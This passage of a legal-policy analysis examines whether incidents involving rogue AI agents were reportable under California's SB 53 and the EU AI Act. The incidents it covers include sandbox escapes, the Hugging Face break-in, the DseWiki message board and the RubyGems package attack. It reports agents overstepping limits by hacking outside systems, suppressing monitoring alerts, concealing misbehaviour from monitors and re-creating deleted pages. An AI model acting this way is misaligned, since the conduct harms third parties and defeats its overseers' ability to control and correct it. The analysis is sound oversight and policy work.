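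These agents acted without anyone's authorisation, so they fit the definition of a rogue agent, but there is little sign that they deceived Anthropic. Anthropic and its contractor had misled the models about their surroundings. Guru first said that the models believed they were still inside the exercise, but later said that Claude had realised it had internet access. Even so, noticing and using an open connection is not deception unless the model also conceals it.

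According to Guru, one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would not have required a report of that intrusion even if the model had lied to Anthropic throughout. Guru suggested that legislators might need to reconsider how much training computation brings a model under the law, since less capable models are now doing dangerous things too.

Mission Local reports that Meta has also disclosed an incident in which its AI gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. It also cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and says that SB 53 did not cover any of these cases. That conclusion is Mission Local's own, and it is hard to check when little is known about what the agents concealed. A website's owner may not be able to tell whether an agent that took over the site had first deceived its developer's monitors.

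In July, when OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures, KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had none. Meta's later disclosure supports this. If such events are not reportable, Cal OES cannot tell from the reports it receives whether a company has had no containment failures or has kept quiet about them.

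### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In his office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

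The cover of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and the section of its Civil Code on public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community. It does not list SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of another statute can support a claim under it. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the first claim concerns misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other people's systems, and its summary does not mention a failure to report a critical safety incident.

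The state is suing under older laws and asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far less than the $1 million maximum under SB 53. This suggests that Bonta's office did not see a clear breach of the reporting duty. But the office may also have chosen the older laws for the other remedies it is seeking, an order that would change how OpenAI tests its models and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

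In the allegation most relevant to incident reporting, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK, citing the complaint, writes that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. The figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks. Some of the episodes may have been minor, and "loss of control" here does not necessarily match the statutory category.

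Even with those cautions, the two figures differ by more than 50 incidents. Bonta learned the larger number through an investigation in which he had subpoenaed OpenAI. He alleges that the company then obstructed him by refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. The complaint alleges that its answers so far have consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026) reported the same allegation in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* and had asked OpenAI for comment.

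Some of the other alleged incidents would be hard for anyone outside OpenAI to discover. Bonta alleges that groups of experimental agents broke into the company's own infrastructure, where no other company would have seen the attack, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. In another alleged incident, on 20 September, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before staff stepped in.

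Another allegation comes closer to the deception category than anything known about the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The phrase "able to" leaves it unclear how far the agents went. If they did this by deception during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and OpenAI could dispute only the condition on catastrophic risk.

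Bonta's theory of the case is hard to reconcile with the deception category. He dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Weaker monitoring by OpenAI would strengthen this negligence claim, but it would also mean that the agents had less need to deceive anyone to get past it. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive their monitors. Both accounts could be true of different agents, or of the same agents at different times.

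OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the incidents and would continue to work with the Attorney General. In his statement to the Associated Press, he cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards.

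OpenAI adopted its own disclosure policy on 16 September, promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. That is a lower threshold than any of SB 53's four categories, but OpenAI decides what meets it and can withdraw the policy at any time. Reuters also found that OpenAI and other developers had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

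## What the EU AI Act defines as a serious incident

The EU AI Act has no counterpart to California's deception category, which an event can meet before it has harmed anyone. Both of the Act's duties to report incidents use a single definition, in Article 3(49), and every part of it requires a harm. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of four kinds of harm:

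- (a) someone's death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- (b) a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) an infringement of duties in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious damage to property or to the environment.

*AI Act incident notification* points out that one of these is enough. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a PDF edition of the same analysis, reads the definition as covering an outcome that has actually happened, not one that is only possible.

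A serious incident can involve much less harm than a catastrophe under the state laws. The Act has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so an agent could cause a serious incident by wrecking the machinery of a single factory.

### Two duties that share the definition

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occurred. A system is high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or acting as a safety component in a medical device. *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate.

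The second duty, in Article 55(1)(c), is more likely to apply to a rogue agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, which is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. Article 73 would be relevant if, for example, an agent that a company uses to sort job applications started logging in to the applicants' private accounts.

Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules apply.

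The Act also required the Commission to issue guidance on this duty by 2 August 2025 (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*). The Commission published a draft almost two months late, on 26 September, and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). It does not appear to have adopted a final version. The draft still has bracketed gaps where the Commission meant to add examples (European Commission, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*).

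The Commission states in the draft that the document does not cover the duty in Article 55(1)(c), and *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, confirms this. But both duties depend on the same definition, so the draft is still useful evidence of how the Commission understands it. A model provider or the AI Office could argue for a different reading.

### How serious the harm must be

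In the draft, the European Commission counts harm to health as serious if, for example, it is life-threatening, puts someone in hospital or impairs a bodily function, even temporarily. A serious psychological illness also counts. This definition is narrower than California's requirement of bodily injury because it excludes minor injuries, such as a cut that needs a plaster, but broader because nobody has to be physically injured.

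Critical infrastructure, such as a power network, is whatever is necessary to provide an essential service. Its disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The draft's examples include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, and the loss of patient records or financial transactions that nobody can reliably restore. If an agent caused a regional blackout and engineers restored the power the next day, the blackout would probably not qualify, though a death during it would. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, has a lower threshold, because operators must report an incident that is merely capable of causing severe disruption.

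The harm in part (c) is the easiest for a rogue agent to cause without hurting anyone. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts that protection into effect. If an agent breaks into a company and reads its customer records, the incident may therefore involve an infringement of obligations that protect a fundamental right. Unlike the other three parts of the definition, part (c) doesn't include the word "serious".

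In its draft, the Commission nevertheless proposes that only infringements which "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" should be reportable, because authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action. Its examples are recruitment and credit systems that discriminate against whole groups. An agent that copied a hospital's patient database might meet this threshold, but one that read a dozen people's emails would not.

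A company that protected its data properly has not broken the GDPR's security rules, even if it suffers a break-in. The infringement would then have to lie with whoever was responsible for the agent. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that the company may still have to tell its data protection authority about the breach, even if no human attacker was involved. That notice comes from the victim, under a different law from the AI Act, and doesn't have to identify an AI model.

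The European Commission proposes to judge damage to property by whether the property can still serve its intended purpose. Repairs should cost more than 5% of the purchase price, though cost is not decisive. Authorities should also consider whether the owner can restore the property and how the damage affects other people's livelihoods and operations. A server full of an intruder's programs may be useless until engineers rebuild it, but that may take only a day. The draft's section on property does not mention data, so an agent that deleted a company's records and every backup might cause a serious incident in the EU only if data counts as property or the records belonged to critical infrastructure. In California, the deletion would not count as a loss of control if nobody was injured.

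### When an agent's actions lead to a harm

Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The link can be indirect. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the result, and the patient receives the wrong treatment. An agent that deleted a clinic's appointments could cause a serious incident if a patient missed urgent treatment as a result.

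The Commission would limit this to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a foreseeable way. The limit is there to exclude mistakes by users, and the Commission lists "unexpected system behaviour" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions. A developer who argued that a rogue agent falls outside the limit because it has left its intended purpose altogether might therefore have a weak case. A harmless escape from a sandbox could easily be an incident, but not a serious one, and the Act contains no duty to report incidents that are not serious. The OECD, whose terminology the Commission tries to follow, would call such an escape an "AI hazard", an event that is only potentially harmful.

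Groups of agents make causation harder to establish. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* (2026) criticises the draft for assuming that each incident involves one system failing once. If 700 agents attack a company together, removing any one would probably change nothing, so no single agent meets the test. An authority can treat the group as one system if all 700 run on one developer's models, but if they run on models from several developers, each developer could argue that the attack would have succeeded without its own model.

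### Incidents involving systems and duties on models

The definition covers incidents "of an AI system", while Article 55 applies to providers of models. *AI Act incident notification* describes this as a contradiction in the Act. The mismatch makes little difference for most rogue agents, because a model together with the program that executes its commands fits the Act's definition of an AI system. That definition closely resembles California's definition of an AI model.

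It is less clear how closely the provider's model must be connected to the incident. Article 55 refers only to "serious incidents" and does not specify who built the system. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115*, one of the Act's introductory explanations, describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Like the findings in the state laws, a recital can only guide interpretation. If courts follow this one, a developer would have to report a serious incident caused by a customer's agent that runs on its model, even though the customer wrote the rest of the software.

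Stolen weights are harder to fit into the definition, because weights become part of an AI system only when someone runs them. If a human thief copies them, it is hard to say that an AI system has had an incident or malfunctioned, whereas an AI agent that copies them has clearly done something wrong. Either way, the theft counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four harms.

### Commitment 9 and the reporting template

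Providers can rely on the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with Article 55. Commitment 9 in its safety and security chapter expands the Act's brief reporting duty into a procedure that applies "along the entire model lifecycle".

Signatories must look for serious incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easy for users and other third parties to report incidents to the company or directly to the authorities. A researcher who publishes evidence of a rogue agent could therefore alert a signatory to a serious incident, but only if the event meets the definition.

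The report must identify the model and the chain of events, and describe the resulting harm and its victim. The signatory must investigate the causes itself and eventually supply an analysis that includes the model's outputs and any safeguard failures. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent external investigation.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The law firm act legal describes the template in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Submitting the form is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases. The Commission also wants providers to record information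 before a serious incident occurs, because early signs are easily lost or overwritten. A provider that follows this advice may have good records of a harmless sighting, but neither the advice nor the template requires it to submit them.

### Whether a break-in counts without further harm

The Code sets different reporting deadlines for different outcomes, one of which has no equivalent in Article 3(49). Signatories have five days to report if their model's involvement led to "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The glossary defines exfiltration as the model itself or an unauthorised actor accessing the weights in their secure storage or transferring them out of it. Unlike the state laws, this provision treats a person stealing the weights and a model copying itself in the same way, and it doesn't mention injury.

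If the entry makes such breaches reportable even when they lead to none of the four harms, signatories have to report many more rogue agents than the Act's definition alone would cover. If it only sets a deadline for breaches that do lead to one of those harms, it changes very little.

The wording favours the wider reading, under which a breach is reportable even if no further harm follows. The breach appears, like a death, as an outcome to which the model's involvement has led, and a death is reportable without further harm. Access to weights alone rarely injures anyone or damages property, so the drafters had little reason to mention it if a further harm always had to follow.

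The structure of the Code favours the narrower reading. The entry is in a measure entitled "Reporting timelines", and Commitment 9 is about serious incidents, a term that the Act defines. Under the glossary, the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation. The Code is also a voluntary aid to complying with the Act, so it cannot amend it. On this reading, the entry would still shorten the deadline from 15 days to five when, for example, a cyberattack causes serious harm to property.

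The narrower reading is probably legally correct, so the Commission would struggle to fine a company under Article 55 for failing to report a harmless theft of weights. A signatory would still take a risk by not reporting one, because it relies on the Code to prove its compliance and the AI Office can cite the Code's commitment to report within five days. The Code does not define a "serious" breach, so whether small breaches count is open to argument.

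### Near misses

The Code uses a separate term, "near miss", for an event that might have become a serious incident but did not. An agent's escape from a sandbox may well be a near miss if it causes no harm. Signatories don't have to file an incident report about a near miss, but if a serious incident occurs later, the final report should include any pattern of near misses that seems connected to it.

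A near miss can also reach the AI Office through a signatory's Model Report. The signatory gives the Office this report before releasing a model, and explains in it why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation, and the Code's examples include near misses involving the model or a similar one. The signatory must give the Office access to the updated report within five business days after approving it.

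This is the closest the EU rules come to requiring a report of a sighting without harm. Every signatory must assess the risk of loss of control, so an escape is likely to be relevant to the explanation in the Model Report. But the company judges whether the escape has undermined that explanation, and it only has to finish the update in a "reasonable amount of time". If the agent runs on a model that the company has never released, there may be no Model Report to update. The company would then have to consider whether one of its released models is similar enough for the near miss to matter.

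### Providers that have not signed

A provider that doesn't sign up to the safety chapter has the same duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents. If it doesn't follow a European harmonised standard either, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission could ask for a reporting procedure as good as the one in Commitment 9, and a sensible provider might copy most of it.

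Signing the Code matters for the events that it adds, or may add, to those covered by the Act. A non-signatory has not promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, so it can rely on the definition in Article 3(49) alone. If someone steals its model's weights and nothing else happens, it has a strong argument that it has nothing to report. It also has not agreed to update a Model Report after a near miss. The AI Office can still demand information from it, but the Office must first learn that there is something to ask about.

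### The five cases under the EU definition

The table assumes that a covered provider knows its model was involved. The last column shows the result for a signatory if the Code's entry on cybersecurity breaches applies even when a breach causes no further harm.

| Case | Article 3(49) | Wider reading of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer finds its own agent outside the sandbox | No, unless the agent infringed data protection rights | Yes, if the agent seriously breached another system |
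| 2. Company finds an agent in its network | No, unless the agent infringed data protection rights | Yes, if the intrusion is serious |
| 3. Hosting firm finds an agent on an open-weight model | No | No: the agent has paid for its server and broken into nothing |
| 4. Researchers find traces of many agents on a website | No | No, unless the agents broke into the site |
| 5. A model's weights are running elsewhere | No | Yes, whoever made the copy |

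In cases 1 and 2, the result under the Act may depend on what the agent happened to read, and its ability to escape or attack makes no difference. For example, if two agents broke into the same company by the same method but only one opened the personnel files, only that one would raise a question under part (c).

Case 3 most clearly falls outside the definition. An agent that pays its own rent may be what an early warning system should find, but it has harmed nobody and breached no security. If it had paid with a stolen card, the victim's loss might count as harm to property, but a loss of a few hundred euros would hardly be serious.

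In case 4, the agents are using a public website in a way it allows. The traces may be good evidence of a near miss, and a signatory that recognised its own model in them would have to consider its Model Report. The two readings differ most in case 5. The developer could also dispute whether it has suffered harm to property, since it still has the original weights and can use them as before.

### Whether the Hugging Face incident was reportable

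*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

The first part of this claim is hard to establish from Article 3(49) alone. According to Mondaq, the agents took control of a server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets. Nobody was hurt, the servers were repairable, and there is no sign of permanent disruption to an essential service. Only part (c) could still apply, but the five customer datasets that the agents are known to have opened are unlikely to contain many people's private information. The Commission's draft requires interference on a large scale, so this would not be enough.

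The Code makes the claim much easier to defend. OpenAI is a signatory, and the attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack by any ordinary definition. If the Code's entry on cybersecurity breaches applies without further harm, OpenAI had to report the incident once it knew its models were involved. This part of the argument therefore depends on either that wider reading of the entry or a generous reading of the fundamental rights or property harms.

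Küsters, of the think tank cep, writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they are on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI was running an internal test and had not meant to involve the real world.

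Arnold and Llerena reported that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful one that OpenAI had not released. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, the exemption would no longer cover tests of it. OpenAI could not easily argue that the version with its filters switched off was a different model, because the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model.

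The second reply is that an attack on an outside company is not a test, even if it began during one. The Commission seems to hold a similar view. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that experts have doubted that the Act covers tests before launch, but that a Commission official said it can if a breakout affects the EU market. The official's comment is not a ruling, and it leaves open how large the effect must be. Recital 115 also supports this view by including harm from a model's development, but a recital cannot override an exemption in an article.

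*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) reports that both companies informed the Commission before they went public. That doesn't settle whether the incidents meet the Act's definition, because a company may notify a regulator out of caution, particularly when it admits nothing by doing so.

The second part of the claim, that similar incidents may not be reportable, is better supported. OpenAI's position was harder to defend because of several facts that had little to do with how dangerous the agents were. If all the agents had run on the unreleased model, OpenAI could have relied much more confidently on the exemption for testing. If they had stayed within OpenAI's own infrastructure, as some of the agents in the California complaint allegedly did, there would have been no effect on the EU market and no victim outside the company. A company that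 had not signed the Code could also have disputed that a break-in without lasting damage is a serious incident.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes an incident that Google disclosed in September, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. Whether such an event must be reported depends on what the model read, whether Google had released the model and whether the intrusions count as serious breaches, all of which Google would know long before the AI Office did.

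## What OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission "bilaterally" about their models' break-ins before going public, Commission officials said on 31 July 2026, according to The Indian Express. The companies would send more information, and the Commission had not yet decided whether to follow up more formally. This sounds like a briefing rather than a formal report under Article 55 of the AI Act.

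There is better evidence that OpenAI also filed a formal report. On 23 July the Commission's digital spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it had received a "notification" from OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A notification could be anything from a short email to a completed template. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from September, contrasts the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI reported to the AI Office, with a later one for which it filed no formal report. Fischer and Presta (2026) also write in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the Office.

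No similar evidence has emerged that Anthropic filed a formal report on its three break-ins. A report under Article 55 must cover possible corrective measures, while a company can choose what to include in a briefing. Both companies approached the Commission shortly before it gained the power to fine them, but the duty to report had already applied for almost a year.

### The agents on DseWiki

DseWiki, a German-language website for software developers that anyone can edit, was largely dormant by 2026. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it as a message board. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, according to an EFE report in the newspaper ABC Color. The agents averaged fewer than five edits each, so the scale was apparent only to someone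 who looked at the whole site. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reports about 18,000 messages, which may reflect a different way of counting.

The agents seem to have been taking a web research test, for which OpenAI had given them limited internet access. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that they worked out how to edit public wikis and used them to store results, exchange answers and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get round their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that the agents reportedly made backups when a moderator deleted their pages, and that OpenAI objected to the word "hacking".

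This almost exactly matches test case 4, in which researchers find traces of many agents on a public website. Attribution was unusually easy because the agents had named OpenAI as their developer. The name alone was not proof, since anyone can claim to be an OpenAI system. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own.

Other traces have been harder to attribute. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers in an online group called Swarmchasers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a school chemistry class. Most finds consist of a handful of posts. Many have not been independently confirmed, and most of the new sites have not been traced to a company. If no developer recognises the agents as its own, nobody has a duty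 to report them to the AI Office.

OpenAI knew about DseWiki independently of the researchers. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the incident quiet. The company later said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. It had handled the Hugging Face incident as a conventional security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

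### Whether OpenAI reported the wiki

On 7 September Regnier told reporters that the Commission was fully aware of the wiki incident and had received an incident report from OpenAI. Most news outlets, including Fortune (2026), took the report to be about the wiki incident, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it.

Regnier's quoted words fit either account, because he did not say which incident the report covered and OpenAI had already notified the Commission about Hugging Face in July. But he refused to say when the report had arrived, which would have been odd if he meant a notice he had publicly confirmed six weeks earlier, so the majority account is somewhat more likely. Even if that account is correct, it is impossible to tell without the date whether OpenAI reported the wiki on its own initiative or only because the researchers were about to publish, or already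 had.

OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compares it with the four harms in Article 3(49) and finds that it does not obviously match any of them. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and there was no known infringement of fundamental rights. Thousands of unwanted pages on a dormant wiki also fall well short of serious damage to property. The attempts to exploit flaws in the site come closest to the Code of Practice's entry on cyberattacks, but there is no sign that they led to a serious breach, so the incident looks more like a near miss.

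OpenAI might also have relied on the exemption for testing before a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that neither the company nor the Commission has publicly addressed this. The exemption is harder to apply here than in the Hugging Face case, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions and OpenAI deliberately gave these agents access to the real web.

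Hennis suggests that concern for its reputation might lead a company to report such an incident anyway. OpenAI had just conceded that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of its duty would have looked bad. He also points out that the Code suggests signatories monitor public forums and software repositories to learn how their models behave after release. The Next Web criticises a system that depends on the provider noticing an incident first. But if Reuters is right, OpenAI noticed the wiki weeks before the public heard of it, and the problem was that it could decide for itself whether the incident was serious enough to report.

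### The attack on RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download Ruby code packages. On 11 May, the day the activity on DseWiki began, agents started flooding RubyGems with malicious packages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reported that the registry's operator stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 files.

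The agents were collecting public documents from the websites of British local authorities. A related site automatically builds documentation for new Ruby packages. The agents hid code in their packages that ran on that site's servers during the build and fetched the public documents. They also tried to steal users' API keys, the credentials that programs use to log in, through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until more than two months later. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) writes that it is not clear whether the attempts succeeded.

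RubyGems was at first in the same position as the company in case 2. Its security team could see and stop the attack, but nobody publicly traced it to OpenAI for four months. On 11 September, three of the four DseWiki researchers did so in a report for the nonprofit Nightingale Collective. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. The agents had also opened 49 of the same files as the DseWiki agents and fetched documents by the same methods. Willison found this resemblance the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents, which were sighted after the RubyGems attack, were its own.

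OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they did so "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison saw two possible explanations and thought both were bad. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face break-in, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems.

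A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, which had not filed a formal report. OpenAI's statement about benign tasks may imply that it did not consider the incident serious, but the company did not give this as its reason for not filing.

It is less clear than for DseWiki whether OpenAI had a duty to file. None of the harms in Article 3(49) clearly applies, since the registry recovered within days and the documents were public. However, OpenAI has signed the Code, and running hidden code on another organisation's servers is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, even if the code only collects council documents. If the Code's entry on cybersecurity breaches covers attacks that cause no further harm, OpenAI arguably had to report this one once it knew its agents were responsible. Fischer and Presta write that the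 Commission's guidance, which is not binding, also includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. OpenAI could still argue that the breach was not serious, particularly if no agent obtained a key.

### What separated the reported incidents from the others

| Incident | Effect on others | Who revealed the AI company's role | What the Commission received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents broke into internal systems | OpenAI | A notification, probably a formal report |
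| Anthropic's three break-ins | Models entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic | A briefing, with no known formal report |
| DseWiki | Agents made thousands of edits | Independent researchers | A report according to most outlets, none according to Euractiv |
| RubyGems | Registry closed to new users for four days | Independent researchers | No formal report by 18 September |

Harm alone does not explain which incidents OpenAI reported. RubyGems suffered more disruption than DseWiki, but the Commission expressly denied having a formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI reported the less harmful of the two incidents if the majority account is right, or only the most serious of its three incidents if Euractiv is right. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

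Location does not explain it either. Of OpenAI's three targets, only DseWiki was clearly a European site, while Hugging Face is based in the United States. Publicity may have prompted a report about the wiki, but RubyGems also received plenty of press coverage, and a week later OpenAI had not filed a report about it.

The best explanation is probably how OpenAI classified each incident. It handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, so its staff may have had a procedure for notifying authorities. It treated the wiki as misalignment and described the agents' work on RubyGems as benign. This explanation fits Euractiv's account best. If the majority account is right, OpenAI departed from its classification once, when the wiki was about to become public or already had. This conclusion is tentative because there are so few cases and there may be reports that neither side has mentioned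 in public.

OpenAI's conduct outside Europe also suggests that its internal procedures matter. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

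### The Commission's information requests

After the DseWiki findings, members of the European Parliament urged the AI Office to "use its new powers" instead of leaving companies to report their own incidents (Benton, 2026). Voluntary answers had already proved unreliable in the United States, where two members of Congress asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. One of them said the company refused to answer.

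The Commission had first used those powers in late August, when it demanded information from AI developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported this on 26 August, so the date of 29 August in a law firm's analysis on Mondaq is probably too late. One set of requests covered the safety and security of the most advanced models, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

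The Commission did not initially name the recipients. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*, an article on the Bulgarian site Таралеж.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to a summary of the report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal questions. Constantin had not independently verified the report. A few days earlier, Virkkunen had told the AI Act's scientific panel that the Commission was asking, among other things, whether companies run their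 models in environments the models cannot break out of. The other topics she has mentioned are external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. These topics match the safety requests of August, so the formal questions may be those same requests.

None of those topics is incident reporting, so the Commission could finish its inquiry into how the companies contain their models without deciding whether they should have reported the break-ins. Stegmüller noted in mid-October that the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still considered it unclear whether OpenAI had been required to report the Hugging Face attack.

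The Commission would also have to defend its view, which Regnier stated publicly in October, that the Act can apply to tests when a breakout affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, disagree, according to La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. They argue that the Act covers neither research and development nor testing, and that this leaves Europeans exposed to "dangerous experiments". A company under investigation could cite their argument in its defence.

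## Who must report, and who is likely to see an agent first

All of these laws put the duty to report mainly on the company that developed the model. Most people likely to notice a rogue agent work somewhere else and usually have no duty to tell anyone.

### Which developers the laws cover

California and New York require only frontier developers, those that train models using more than 10^26 operations, to report. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner. A small frontier developer owned by a technology giant therefore counts as large.

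The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. The true number is probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much computation they use. In August, Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the California Assembly that one of the models in the company's break-ins was not a frontier model, which suggested that the others were.

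Someone who traces an agent to its developer may therefore not know whether the developer has a duty to report it. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the thresholds, SB 53 requires it to aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the department is inviting public comments on all three definitions through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

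The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can try to rebut this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up with such a model has the same duty as Google to report serious incidents. The "provider" is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

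### Small frontier developers must report but face no fine

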